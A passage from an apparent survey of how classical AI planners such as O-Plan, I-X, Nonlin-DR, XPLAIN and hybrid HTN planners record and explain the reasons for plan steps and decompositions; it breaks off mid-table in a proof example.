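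If a reason no longer holds, the program can make a different choice at that point, or add steps that restore the missing condition and then return to the old sequence. In *Planning for Complex Tasks*, Veloso extended the method to combine several old cases, and tested it on 1,000 transport problems with up to 20 goals each. With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, the planner solved all 1,000 with its records and 458 without them. Of the 458 problems solved both ways, replay gave a shorter plan for 211 and a longer one for 79. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the records, because the planner chose at random wherever it had no guidance.

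Replay has a drawback for anyone checking the plans. The program accepts an old choice without looking for a better one, as long as nothing in the new problem contradicts the recorded reasons for it. An arbitrary choice has no reasons to contradict, so the program can copy it from one plan into many others. Veloso and Carbonell considered a version that would reopen arbitrary choices to improve the plan, but had not built it.

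### How much a person could read

Someone could use a decision graph to find what would change if a decision were different. In the Paris journey, the pointers from "cross from Dover to Calais" lead to everything that a different port would affect.

The graph is much less useful for finding the reason for a choice. In the original plan, the traveller reached Calais at 19.30 and left for Paris at 08.02 the next day. In the revised plan, the traveller arrived at the same time but left at 21.00 that evening. A reader might ask why the first plan included a night in Calais. (The times in Croft's version can't all be right, since the evening train gets to Paris in 42 minutes, but the question would arise with any timetable.) The graph identifies the function that selected the morning train, but a person would have to read the function's code to find out what criteria it used and whether it checked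 the evening train at all.

The graph also does not record decisions the program has withdrawn. After the cancellation, it contains the 16.30 train but not the 16.00 one, so a reader of the new plan would not learn that there had been an earlier plan or why it failed. Prodigy/Analogy keeps failed alternatives, which makes its records more informative. However, Veloso and Carbonell warn that the recorded cause of failure is the reason a line of search ended, and the alternative at the start of that line may not have caused the failure.

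Some of these researchers intended people to take part in the decisions. Nonlin reported its choices to the user, and Tate had kept the relevant code in one place so that the user could eventually discuss them with the program, but nobody implemented the dialogue. Polyak and Tate describe a later form of Prodigy/Analogy in which users could make the planning decisions themselves and attach their own justifications to the plan. Croft's planner, MODPLAN, could stop at a choice and let the user decide. The user needed enough information about the plan to choose well, but a planner's full internal state was far more than anyone could use.

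## How did O-Plan make the reasons part of the plan?

Nonlin's goal structure and decision graph were working tables inside one program. Its successor at Edinburgh, O-Plan (Open Planning Architecture), kept the goal structure and made the planner's list of unfinished work part of the plan. By 2006, Austin Tate and his colleagues had developed this arrangement into a general format for plans, with a place to record the reason for each part.

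### One cycle of the planner

O-Plan begins with a plan that is complete but has flaws, and it removes the flaws one by one. In *O-Plan*, Currie and Tate (1991) use building a house as an example. The first plan consists of a start, a finish and one activity, "build house". Its flaw is that no agent can execute "build house" directly. The planner adds this flaw to its agenda, the list of things it still has to deal with. Tate later renamed the flaws "issues" because some are opportunities, not faults.

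Tate, Drabble and Kirby (1994), in *O-Plan2*, explain how the second version of the program works through its agenda. Each cycle goes roughly like this:

1. A controller chooses an issue that is ready for processing.
2. It passes the issue to a knowledge source, a part of the program that handles one type of issue. One knowledge source decomposes tasks, for example, and another satisfies conditions.
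3. The knowledge source changes the plan. It can add activities, orderings and conditions, and it often adds new issues to the agenda.
4. Constraint managers check the plan's times, resources, objects and conditions. They report conflicts and possible remedies, but the knowledge source decides what to do.

The plan is finished when no issues remain. The first O-Plan tended to start with the issues that left the least choice. It decomposed a task with only one method before a task with several, because the steps of that one method were certain to be in the final plan.

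The *O-Plan Task Formalism Manual*, from AIAI, the Edinburgh institute where Tate worked, includes a house-building example with a deliberate mistake that shows how the cycle handles a bad choice. The example has two methods for "install services", and the subcontractor in one of them fails to lay storm drains. The method for "build house" has an unsupervised condition that somebody else will lay them. If the planner tries the faulty method first, the knowledge source gives the controller the other method to save, then adds the faulty method's steps to the plan. When the planner later checks the storm drain condition, it finds no step that lays the drains, and it can't add one to satisfy an unsupervised condition. The knowledge source then "poisons" the plan, marking it as a dead end, and the controller goes back to the saved method.

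O-Plan's goal structure holds slightly more than Nonlin's. Each entry records how the planner satisfied a condition as well as which steps supply it. In one of Currie and Tate's examples, the entry for one block being on another carries the note "achieved by linking", meaning the planner used steps already in the plan and put them in a suitable order. Such notes let an auditor distinguish a step the planner added for a purpose from one that happened to be useful.

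### Plans as sets of constraints

Tate's 1996 paper *Representing Plans as a Set of Constraints* puts O-Plan's plans into a general form, I-N-OVA. It treats a plan as a set of constraints on what may happen when agents carry it out. "Build a house" on its own permits a huge number of ways to go about the work, and every activity, ordering or limit in the plan rules some of them out. The letters stand for five kinds of constraint:

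| Part | What it holds | Example from a half-finished house plan |
|---|---|---|
| I, issues | work still to do on the plan, which will lead to more constraints | decompose "install services" |
| N, nodes | activities to include, each with a beginning and an end | "erect frame and roof" |
| O, orderings | relations between points in time | the foundations come before the frame |
| V, variables | restrictions on objects the planner hasn't chosen yet | the plumber and the electrician are different people |
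| A, auxiliary | conditions, resources, authority and any other limits | the foundations are finished when work on the frame starts |

Orderings and variables have their own letters because the auxiliary constraints often refer to them. For instance, a limit on the number of bricklayers has to refer to both the bricklayers and the period when they work. Nodes are separate because, as AIAI's *&lt;I-N-OVA&gt; Constraint Model of Activity* explains, only a new activity can add unknowns to the plan, such as when it starts and who does it. The other constraints narrow down the unknowns already there.

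Formal models of planning from the same period had equivalents for most of these components. Tate matches the nodes, orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints to a five-part definition by Subbarao Kambhampati, but nothing in that definition corresponds to the issues.

Tate credits Drew McDermott with first noticing the benefit of keeping the issues in the plan. If the agenda exists only in the planner's memory, a half-finished plan is hard to use anywhere else. A colleague who receives one will see "install services" but can't tell whether the planner still has to decompose that task or has deliberately left it for the subcontractor. If the plan lists the issues, the colleague can see what remains to be done and settle some of it by hand. Another program can do the same, even if it works quite differently internally.

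O-Plan2 relied on this. It could stop in the middle of a problem and continue later from the stored plan, as long as nobody had changed the methods or the knowledge sources in the meantime. It also divided the work among three agents, one to set the task, one to make the plan and one to carry it out, which communicated by exchanging pieces of plan. If an activity failed, the executing agent could report the failure to the planner as a new flaw in the plan, which the planner could handle like any other.

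The issues explain little about a finished plan, however, because each one disappears when the planner resolves it. The final house plan shows the drains and the wiring, but not the issue that led the planner to add them. Tate mentions Remap, a system for large software projects that recorded each issue and how people had resolved it. I-N-OVA had no fixed place for recording the resolution.

*Plan Ontology based on &lt;I-N-OVA&gt; Constraint Model of Activity* (Tate, 1996) describes a related object model, then still under development, that fills part of this gap. The model labels every constraint with the agent who added it and marks it as a firm requirement or a preference. With those labels, a site manager could tell a deadline that the client insists on from one that the planner introduced.

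### Steps that supply fuel or permission

A goal structure entry explains a step by a fact that the step makes true, but some steps have other purposes. A rescue crew may land at a depot just to take on fuel, or radio headquarters to get permission to enter a closed area. Tate's Triangle Model, the basis for O-Plan's description of activities, handles these purposes the same way as conditions.

Tate draws each activity as a triangle, with the activity at the top, its decomposition underneath, and time running from left to right. The authority, conditions and resources it requires enter on the left, and the authority, effects and resources it provides leave on the right. The planner can reach an activity from the top, when it has a task to decompose, or from the right, when it needs something the activity provides. Either route gives a reason for the activity to be in the plan. Currie and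 Tate's 1991 triangle was similar but had only conditions on the left and effects on the right.

A schema in O-Plan's version of Task Formalism has a line for each of these uses:

| Line in the schema | What the planner can use the schema for |
|---|---|
| `expands` | to carry out or decompose a matching activity |
| `only_use_for_effects` | to make a required condition true |
| `only_use_for_resources` | to change the supply of a resource, normally by producing more |
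| `only_use_for_authority` | to change the authority to plan or to execute |

The schema for the basement floor has the first two. Its `expands` line gives the job, pouring the floor, and its `only_use_for_effects` line gives the fact this makes true, "basement floor laid".

The planner can use this schema when "decorate" calls for the job by name. It can also use the schema when another step needs a basement floor, if that condition is of the "achieve" type, which lets the planner add new actions.

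Side effects go on a separate `effects` line. Currie and Tate explain that this division separates effects that would be a reason for using a schema from those that wouldn't. In the manual's house example, the faulty method for "install services" also strips the wallpaper, which is listed as an ordinary effect. O-Plan checks whether the loss of the wallpaper interferes with anything else, but it would never choose that method in order to remove wallpaper, even if a decorator later needed it off. Whoever writes the schema therefore decides in advance which effects can count as reasons.

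Tate compares the triangle with IDEF, a set of diagram methods that engineers used to model processes. IDEF let modellers show authority and resources as separate inputs to an activity, but it had no direct way to distinguish types of output or show where each was meant to go. Experienced modellers put this information in labels and notes.

### What the program could actually do

Much of the Triangle Model remained a design. The Task Formalism manual opens with a warning that the program doesn't accept everything the manual describes. Several of the missing features would have held reasons:

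| Feature in the design | State in the program |
|---|---|
| authority statements in schemas | not in use, with only simple authority management elsewhere |
| seven classes of resource | one class, a fixed stock that can only run down |
| a notepad for the overall strategy and the choices made | not supported |
| stated preferences between methods | not supported |

Only one class of resource worked in O-Plan, and schemas couldn't produce resources of that class. O-Plan could therefore check whether a plan stayed within a fixed budget, but it couldn't add a refuelling stop to produce fuel. This left little use for `only_use_for_resources`.

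The manual suggests getting around this for workers and equipment by describing them with ordinary facts. A workman's status changes from "unallocated" to "allocated" when a job starts, and back when the job ends. The manual advises authors to include the allocation's purpose in the status, so that a parallel job doesn't treat the allocation as its own. A supervised condition protects the status while the job lasts. The goal structure therefore holds the reason for an allocation, even though the planner doesn't treat workers specially.

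Tate's object model describes the notepad as a part of O-Plan that holds information about decisions when the goal structure can't, and suggests using it to track the approach taken in each version of a plan. But the manual for the last release lists the notepad as unsupported, so readers shouldn't expect to find such notes in an actual O-Plan plan. Preferences were also missing, so the planner tried methods in the order it read them from the domain description, adjusted by an estimate of cost. A plan's use of a certain method is therefore weak evidence that any person preferred it.

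The cycle, the agenda and the goal structure worked in the O-Plan2 prototype, which could also act as a simple execution agent. So O-Plan recorded which steps supplied which conditions, as Nonlin had, and showed what was left to do. It did not yet keep a general record of why each item was in the plan.

### Annotations in I-X

The Edinburgh group's next programme, I-X, extended the approach from planning to design and other tasks in which people and software make something together. Its planner is I-Plan, and its plan format is I-N-C-A, for issues, nodes, constraints and annotations. The constraints include the earlier format's orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints, and the annotations can hold any information about the plan, including its rationale.

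Wickler, Potter and Tate (2006), in *Recording Rationale in &lt;I-N-C-A&gt; for Plan Analysis*, define a plan as a 4-tuple (I, N, C, A):

- I is the set of unresolved issues. Each has a label and names a change that the planner has to make. The issue `achieve(p,τ)` means that proposition p has to be true at time τ, and `refine(a)` means that the planner has to decompose activity a.
- N is the set of activities, both the primitive ones and the larger ones that they carry out.
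- C is the set of constraints, such as `before(v1,v2)` for an ordering or `cond(p,v)` for a condition that has to hold at time v.
- A is the set of annotations.

An annotation that records a reason has the form

`la:r(lp:O, lm:M, O1, …, On)`

`la`, `lp` and `lm` are labels. O is something in the plan, M is the issue that the planner was resolving when it added O, and r is a rationale predicate, which specifies how O and M are related. Any other objects needed to explain the addition come last. M is no longer in the set I because the planner has resolved it, but the annotation preserves M and its connection to O, which a finished I-N-OVA plan had lost.

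The paper defines two rationale predicates. `nadi` applies to an activity that the planner added by refining a larger one, and `naap` to an activity that it added to achieve a proposition. In the paper's search and rescue examples, `rescue(ip)` is the task of rescuing an isolated person, and `fly(ac1,loc1,loc2)` is a flight by aircraft ac1 from loc1 to loc2. Wickler and colleagues give these examples separately, but an invented method called `air_rescue` can connect them. Its two steps are flying to the person's location and winching them aboard.

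The plan begins with one activity and one issue:

```
N:  n1:rescue(ip)
I:  m1:refine(rescue(ip))
```

The planner applies `air_rescue`. This adds the two steps, with the flight first, and resolves the issue, so that I is now empty. The planner then writes an annotation for each new activity:

```
N:  n1:rescue(ip)
    n2:fly(ac1,loc1,loc2)
    n3:winch(ip,ac1)
A:  a1:nadi(n2:fly(ac1,loc1,loc2), m1:refine(rescue(ip)), air_rescue)
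    a2:nadi(n3:winch(ip,ac1), m1:refine(rescue(ip)), air_rescue)
```

To answer "why is this flight here?", a person or program looks for the annotation that lists n2 first, which is a1. The flight is there because the planner had to carry out `rescue(ip)` and did so by `air_rescue`, which includes this flight.

If there are two people to rescue and the aircraft makes the same flight twice, only the labels distinguish the two flights, and each flight could have a different reason.

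Now suppose that the method is `winch_rescue`, also invented, which has only the winching step. It requires the aircraft to be at loc2 at time t3, when the winching starts, but doesn't specify how the aircraft gets there. Refining `rescue(ip)` with this method adds n3, the condition `cond(at(ac1,loc2),t3)` and a new issue:

```
I:  m2:achieve(at(ac1,loc2),t3)
```

The aircraft is at loc1. The planner searches the domain for an activity whose effect matches `at(ac1,loc2)`, finds `fly`, fills in the aircraft and the two places, and adds the flight with this annotation:

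```
A:  a3:naap(n2:fly(ac1,loc1,loc2), m2:achieve(at(ac1,loc2),t3), at(ac1,loc2))
```

This time the reason for the flight is that it gets the aircraft to loc2 by t3. Someone who wants to know why the aircraft has to be there can look up t3, find that winching starts then, and follow the `nadi` annotation on the winching step to `rescue(ip)`. Wickler and colleagues suggest a second annotation to record that the flight is ordered before t3 for the same reason.

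The two kinds of reason support different conclusions when something changes. Suppose the aircraft is already at loc2. The `naap` annotation shows that the flight was included only to get the aircraft to loc2, so the crew can drop it. The `nadi` annotation shows only that the method includes a flight. To learn whether the flight is still needed, the crew would have to compare its effects with the conditions of the winching step.

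If the planner had known that the aircraft was already at loc2, it could have resolved the issue without adding an activity. Wickler and colleagues note that an `achieve` issue can be resolved this way and that one type of issue may therefore need several predicates, but they define only the one for adding an activity. They also define none for orderings that keep one step from undoing another's effect, which are hard to explain from Nonlin's table. The form would allow such a predicate, since orderings are labelled like other parts of the plan.

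The paper concludes that a plan with these annotations can explain its own structure to someone who doesn't know the planning algorithm. That seems right about the algorithm, but the reader still needs the domain description. Annotation a1 contains only the name `air_rescue`, not the method itself, so the reader must look up the method to check that it includes a flight. The paper also acknowledges that these annotations don't record why the planner preferred one refinement to another.

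Wickler and colleagues expected agents to send these reasons to each other along with requests. A helicopter crew asked to fly to loc2 might want to know why before agreeing, and the plan they received would already include the annotation. Wickler and colleagues compared this to proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The comparison gives annotations too much credit, because they record what the planner did but don't prove anything about whether the flight is safe.

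The paper calls the scheme "a framework and tentative steps" and reports no planner run that produced such annotations. I-Plan did become a working program. In *I-Plan*, Dalton explains how a user can set up a problem, expand activities by hand, run the automatic planner, request an alternative plan, or check a plan by simulating its execution.

### Is this kind of planning intelligible to people?

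*Intelligible AI Planning* (Tate, 2000) argues that people can follow HTN planning, even when powerful solvers do part of the work. Its main evidence is a comparison with Gary Klein's studies of how people decide in military operations, firefighting and other dangerous situations. Klein found that they chose a course of action that would work and adapted it as circumstances changed, and rarely compared options at length.

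Tate matches these habits to features of the Edinburgh planners and of AI planning more generally. Methods are human-scale blocks of procedure, typically with five to eight actions ("decorate" has six, though "build house" has ten). A planner can leave a block unexpanded where nobody needs the detail, rule out methods that don't fit the situation until one obvious choice remains, and stop at the first plan that meets the essential criteria. When Tate sent Klein the comparison, Klein replied that he felt "a strong kinship" with the work. His main concern was how Tate would achieve all this, and he warned that AI's constraints might get in the way.

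At best, the comparison shows that the planner and the expert approach problems in similar ways. An observer may still not understand either of them. By Tate's account, the people Klein studied attributed their quick decisions to training, experience or even ESP, so a program that closely resembled them would be no easier to question.

Tate's claim covers both the finished plan and the process of making it, but it is more convincing for the plan. People wrote the names in the decomposition tree, and a reader can stop at "install services" without reading the plumbing details. O-Plan2 could also show a plan's effects in the world. In a demonstration about building a space station, a user selected a step and saw drawings of the station as it would look at that point.

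The Edinburgh papers contain some evidence against the claim as it applies to the process. The first O-Plan allowed users to make every choice in every cycle, but Currie and Tate admit that even experienced users found it very difficult to take effective control, which they blame on the complexity of planning itself. The simpler cycle in I-Plan's design, which Tate sums up as "handle issues, respect constraints", may help. A user could see which issue a solver was working on and what it returned, but the search inside the solver would be no clearer than before.

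Tate does not report testing whether people understood the plans or the process, for instance by asking them to explain a step or find a mistake. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, a later chapter from Edinburgh, repeats the claim in almost the same words, with I-N-C-A as the plan format.

How well a reader understands a plan also depends on who wrote the methods. Currie and Tate say that describing a domain in Task Formalism remained difficult, and that choosing condition types made the work more suitable for an AI specialist than for a domain expert. If the writer made an odd choice, such as putting the basement floor under "decorate", the annotations would record it as the reason for the job.

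## Can a planner say why it chose one decomposition over another?

Someone who finds a helicopter flight in a rescue plan may want to know which method put it there, why the planner chose that method instead of sending a boat, or why anyone should carry out a rescue that way. I-X's annotations record the method, but not why the planner preferred it or whether it is sound. An auditor needs separate answers to those last two questions, because a planner can choose badly among sound methods or have only an unsound one available.

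### Questions, options and criteria

Designers of software and other artifacts also have to explain their choices, and some keep a design rationale, a record of the questions, options and criteria they considered. Tate regarded a plan as a special kind of design, so a similar record should suit planning. *Applying Design Space Analysis To Planning* (Polyak, 1998) takes up this idea. In Polyak's view, a complete solution contains a plan, the context in which it applies and an argument that justifies it, but planners usually leave out the argument.

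For the argument, Polyak borrowed a notation called Questions, Options, Criteria (QOC), which MacLean, Young, Bellotti and Moran had described in 1991. A QOC diagram has three sets of items, and three relations connect them:

- alt(O, Q): option O is one possible answer to question Q
- a(C, O): criterion C either supports option O or counts against it
- s(Q, O): question Q arises only if someone takes option O

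In the earlier journey example, the question is how to get from x to y, and the options are to take a taxi, walk or fly. A long distance counts against walking, and a small budget against flying. Choosing to fly raises the question of which airport to use.

The inventors of QOC meant designers to draw QOC diagrams alongside the design, not as a log of what they had done. A designer can therefore add an option nobody thought of at the time, or a better criterion for a choice already made. Polyak had a planner write the diagrams as it worked, so his diagrams contain only the options and criteria the program used.

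### A logged run on the Sussman anomaly

The program, Nonlin-DR, is a modified version of the University of Maryland's reimplementation of Nonlin. It treats each item on the planner's agenda as a small set of linked questions and exports one graph per item when the plan is finished.

Polyak demonstrated it on the Sussman anomaly, a block-stacking problem that a planner can't solve by finishing one goal before starting the next. Block C sits on A, and B is on the table. The goals are A on B and B on C. If the planner first puts C on the table and A on B, it can't move B without undoing that work. If it starts by putting B on C, A is left under both blocks. The short solution interleaves the two goals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

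Nonlin-DR found this solution. These are the main choices in its log:

| Question | Options | Criteria in the log | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal comes first? | A on B; B on C | first in the list | A on B |
| How can the plan achieve it? | use what is already in the plan; expand the goal with a schema; backtrack; fail | nothing in the plan achieves it; a matching schema exists | expand |
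| Where should C go, to clear the top of A? | the table; onto B | first in the list | the table |
| How should the plan avoid covering B too early? | put B on C before putting A on B; put A on B before the point where B must be clear | first in the list | B on C first |

The criteria for expanding the goal are proper reasons, because the planner found nothing in the plan that would put A on B and then found a schema that could. But wherever two options looked workable, the planner took the first. Polyak calls this criterion "linear selection", and in the graph it supports the first option and counts against all the others.

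Polyak points out that the choice of the table was lucky. If the other option had come first in the list, the planner would have moved C onto B and then had to move it again to the table. The order of the two stacking steps was lucky too. In the other order, A would have been on top of B when B needed to be clear, and the planner would have had to take it off again.

Someone who saw only the finished plan could give a much better explanation, which is that C shouldn't go on B because B is about to move. That is a good argument for the plan, but it played no part in the planner's choice. A faithful record can show that there was no good reason for a choice, even when the choice was right. This matters to an auditor deciding whether to trust the planner's next plan, since the same rule may pick the worse option when the list is in a different order.

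The auditor can't see from the log how many extra moves the rejected option would have required. The only criterion recorded against putting C on B is that this option came second. Polyak identified the wasted move by thinking through the alternative, which a program could also do afterwards.

Polyak expected the graphs to help with debugging. If the planner produces a faulty plan or finds none, someone can look for the choice that caused the problem and correct the precondition, effect or variable behind it. The graphs could also show how planners with different selection rules handle the same problem. Polyak tests neither use, and concedes that the blocks domain offers few interesting alternatives and that this planner's criteria are very basic.

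### Why a failed search rarely explains a choice

Wickler and colleagues argue that even when a planner has tried an option and abandoned it, it usually has no better reason to record than the option's place in a list. A search-based planner gives up an option when every line of search below it has failed, and those lines may fail for many different reasons.

To extend their rescue example, suppose the planner tries a boat before the helicopter. It can choose among three boats, two harbours and four crews, which makes 24 combinations. Some fail because the boat is too slow, some because the harbour is closed, and the rest because the crew goes off duty too soon, so the planner turns to the helicopter. Its reason for not sending a boat is the list of 24 failures, and it has no general way to reduce that list to something a person would accept as an explanation. Veloso and Carbonell's warning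 about the causes of failure in Prodigy/Analogy's records points to the same difficulty.

Some failures are easier to summarise. In the O-Plan manual's house example, every plan that uses the faulty method for "install services" fails for lack of storm drains, so "no storm drains" is a complete explanation. Wickler and colleagues say that extracting useful reasons is impossible in general, which doesn't rule out cases like this one.

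Wickler and colleagues make an exception for forced choices and choices made by a user. If the helicopter was the only method available, recording that fact is enough. If a coordinator picked the helicopter from several open options, the record can include that choice, and somebody can ask the coordinator about it. Wickler and colleagues would keep reasons for preferences in a separate decision structure, but they don't describe one. By then the group had begun to phrase I-X's issues as questions, so the issue of refining an activity became "How can a be accomplished?" One of the question types they adopted is about criteria, which would at least provide a place to record a preference.

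Their argument concerns options that the planner tried. It doesn't apply to Nonlin-DR's choice of the table, because the planner never tried putting C on B. The log could still record a true reason for that choice, since it stored the rule the planner used when it chose, regardless of what happened to the alternatives.

### Plans as arguments

A planner could also compare options by looking for objections to them. *Arguing About Plans* (Ferguson and Allen, 1994) treats a plan as an argument that certain actions will achieve a goal. The argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but new information can overturn it.

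An argument consists of steps of the form Φ → p, where the premises Φ are a reason to believe p. Two steps conflict if their conclusions can't both be true. If arguments A and B contain conflicting steps, and the premises of A's step logically imply the premises of B's, then A is at least as specific as B and defeats it. Roughly, A defeats B if the premises of A's step contain all the information in the premises of B's. An argument is undefeated if every argument that conflicts with it has been defeated.

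In Ferguson and Allen's example, two agents have to get medical supplies onto a cargo ship that leaves at some time between 4:00 and 6:00. A train would bring the supplies to the port at 5:00. A truck would bring them at 3:00 but costs three times as much. The discussion goes like this:

1. Agent A proposes the train. The supplies will be at the port at 5:00, and someone will load them.
2. Agent B objects that the ship may leave at 4:00, in which case the loading will fail. This argument uses A's premises and adds the absence of the ship, so it is more specific and defeats A's.
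3. Agent A replies that the ship may not leave until 6:00, in which case the loading will work. This argument also takes the ship into account. Neither of the two is more specific, so neither comes out undefeated.
4. Agent B proposes the truck. The ship can't leave before 4:00, so nobody can argue that it will be gone at 3:00, and the argument for the truck is undefeated.

Step 1 is possible because the representation allows incomplete plans. Each action has a range of rules, from one that includes all its preconditions to one that includes none and assumes that an attempt will succeed. A's first proposal uses a rule that leaves out the precondition about the ship. A classical planner would not apply the action without that precondition, so B would have no incomplete proposal to criticise.

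This gives the kind of reason a person would want for choosing the truck, which is that the train might miss the ship. It avoids Wickler and colleagues' difficulty because the objection to the train comes from one relevant fact, not from exhausting the search. But Ferguson and Allen get this reason by doing the planning itself through argument, not by extracting it from an ordinary planner. Polyak objects that this requires recasting existing planning algorithms in their formalism, whereas QOC can be added to a planner with much less commitment.

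The argument also shows only that the truck will reach the ship in time, not that catching today's ship is worth three times the price. Specificity can't settle that, and Ferguson and Allen suppose that agent A finds the cost acceptable. They mention resource use as another possible ground for preferring an argument, and say that the agents may have different priorities. Whether a plan is undefeated also depends on what the agents know and how long they have looked for objections. Ferguson (1995) argues for treating plans as arguments specifically in mixed-initiative planning, where people and programs plan together and someone is available to raise objections.

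### Why is the method itself sound?

Even a planner that weighed every option properly would take its methods from a domain description, which seldom includes any justification for them. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addresses this problem for expert systems, programs that give advice by applying specialists' rules. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe and can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

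Swartout's test case was an MIT program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at only slightly more than the useful dose. When the program asked for the patient's calcium level, a doctor could type "why?" The program answered that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. A reader can get the same kind of answer from a decomposition tree by going up from a step to its parents. This answer shows where the question fits in the procedure but doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis.

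The programmer must have known the connection but had no need to put it in the code. Swartout therefore had another program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record its own reasoning as it did so. XPLAIN starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and refines it into more specific goals until it reaches basic operations, much as an HTN planner decomposes a task. It keeps the resulting tree, called the refinement structure, which it builds from two sources of knowledge.

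The domain model contains facts about causes. Low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, which is dangerous.

Each domain principle describes how to achieve a goal. It contains the goal, a method with blanks to fill in, and usually a pattern to look for in the domain model. For the goal of anticipating a drug's toxicity, the pattern is a finding that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding. XPLAIN matches the pattern against the model, finds low potassium and high calcium, and generates a check for each.

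XPLAIN keeps the match, so it can use that record to answer "why?" When the new advisor prompts for the potassium level, it can explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause fibrillation, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium.

In planning terms, a domain principle is a template for methods, and the match explains why a particular method is sound. For the "decorate" schema, a principle might be to do a messy job before any job whose result it would spoil, and the domain model might record that painting drips on floors. Together they would produce both the rule that painting comes before varnishing and the reason for it. If the firm switched to a painting method that didn't drip, it could see that the rule no longer had a purpose.

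Writing down the principles also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that makes a patient more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. XPLAIN's principle for combining several sensitivities requires their effects to add up, and myxedema's effect didn't add to the others. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in the calculation of how quickly the drug leaves the body. The old program could have explained every step of its dose adjustment without revealing that it had accounted for myxedema in the wrong part of the calculation.

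However, XPLAIN could not have explained this correction to a doctor. The requirement that effects add up is a constraint on a principle, and the program had no way to explain constraints, although Swartout acknowledges that this one involves medical knowledge. XPLAIN also could not justify its numerical constants, which it prompted the developer to supply. A doctor could learn that high calcium reduced the dose from 0.25 to 0.20 because the program multiplied it by 0.8, but the causal model contained no numbers to support the choice of 0.8.

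XPLAIN also explains little about why one decomposition is preferred to another. Swartout deliberately left out the problems of choosing between implementations and recovering from dead ends, and where several principles fit a goal, the program uses the most specific. There is also little evidence of how doctors judged the answers. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the old advisor and asked questions aloud, and some asked why it recommended something. Swartout did no formal analysis of those trials and reports no comparable test of XPLAIN, which had reproduced major portions of the advisor, but not all of it.

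### Who records the method writer's reasons?

In most planning systems, nobody records the reasons for choosing one decomposition over another. Polyak and Tate complain that the tools for writing planning domains don't capture the alternatives the writer considered, and they want people to record their reasons as they write. The Edinburgh group did some work on this. Wickler and colleagues mention that the group had used an approach like QOC for libraries of plan schemas as well as for plans, and Polyak's thesis added design rationale to a method for collecting information about a domain and converting it into a form a planner could use.

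A QOC entry for a method needs only a few lines about the options and the criteria, but no program checks whether the criteria are true or whether the method follows from them. XPLAIN derives the method from stated facts and principles, so a bad reason is more likely to cause trouble early, as the one for myxedema did. But the writer has to supply all those facts and principles first. Swartout had expected this to be too hard and planned to build the refinement structures by hand, but came to think that once the knowledge was good enough to explain a program, having a computer write the program took little more effort. Swartout argues that working backwards from an existing program would need the same knowledge and leave more room for ambiguity.

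The best evidence that recording reasons is worthwhile comes from software engineering. Polyak and Tate cite a report by Ramesh and Dhar that, with their Remap system, better quality and fewer costly errors outweighed the cost of capturing the rationale. A planning domain may be a harder case, because the expert who makes the effort to explain a method may not be the person who later questions a plan.

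## How can a record of decompositions be turned into a checkable answer?

A decomposition tree and a set of causal links hold most of what a person needs to work out why a step is in a plan, but following the connections by hand takes a long time when the plan has hundreds of steps. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012) wrote the record out as logical facts and added rules for reasoning with them. A program can then answer "why is this step here?" with a formal proof that anyone can check line by line.

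### Hybrid planning

The method is meant for hybrid planners, which combine HTN planning with SNLP-style causal links. A plan consists of steps, their orderings, variable constraints and causal links. In a finished plan, every step is primitive, a causal link supports every precondition, and no other step can undo a precondition between the step that establishes it and the step that needs it. The planner must also have derived the plan from the initial one by decomposing tasks or by inserting steps, links, orderings and variable constraints.

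In ordinary HTN planning, an abstract task can be little more than a name. In hybrid planning it also has preconditions and effects, and the planner may insert it wherever the plan needs one of those effects, even if no method includes it. Bercher, Höller and colleagues (2017) explain in *User-Centered Planning* that this also lets domain writers check their methods. A program can compare a task's declared effects with those that a method's steps produce, and reject the method if any are missing. This test is weaker than XPLAIN's because it shows that a method works but not why the task should be done that way.

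### Four axioms and a proof

The proofs start from two kinds of fact:

- CR(s, p, s′), a causal relation: step s supplies fact p to step s′.
- DR(s, m, s′), a decomposition relation: method m introduced step s when the planner decomposed s′.

The explanation system takes the causal relations from the plan's causal links. Some planners don't store these links, but a program can compute them afterwards. The finished plan doesn't contain decomposition relations, so the system takes them from a record of how the planner built the plan. It treats the goals as preconditions of a final step, "goal", and the steps of the initial plan as the result of decomposing an imaginary task, "top", using an imaginary method, "mtop".

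Nec(s) means that step s is necessary. Four axioms say when this follows:

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CR(s, g, goal): s supplies one of the goals | Nec(s) |
| 2 | CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′): s supplies something to a necessary step | Nec(s) |
| 3 | DR(s, mtop, top): s is in the initial plan | Nec(s) |
| 4 | DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′): s is part of carrying out a necessary step | Nec(s) |

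An argument can stop at axiom 1 or 3, because the goals and the initial tasks come from whoever set the problem. Axioms 2 and 4 justify a step by its link to another step, s′. Both require s′ to be necessary, since supplying something to an unnecessary step doesn't justify the step that supplies it.

The example is a plan for sending someone a picture from a phone. The abstract task `displayPic` has two steps, `enterAlbum` and `selectPic`. The abstract task `sendPic` has three, `pressSendByEMail`, `chooseRecipient` and `pressSend`. A user asks why it is necessary to enter the album. The proof in the paper works back from the conclusion, but it is easier to check in the other direction:

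| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DR(sendPic, mtop, top) | recorded |
| 2 | Nec(sendPic) | axiom 3, line 1 |
| 3 | DR(pressSendByEMail, sendPicByEMail, sendPic) | recorded |
| 4 | Nec(pressSendByEMail) | axiom 4, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | CR(selectPic, PicSelected, pressSendByEMail) | recorded |
| 6 | Nec(selectPic) | axiom 2, lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | CR(enterAlbum, InAlbumMode, selectPic) | recorded |
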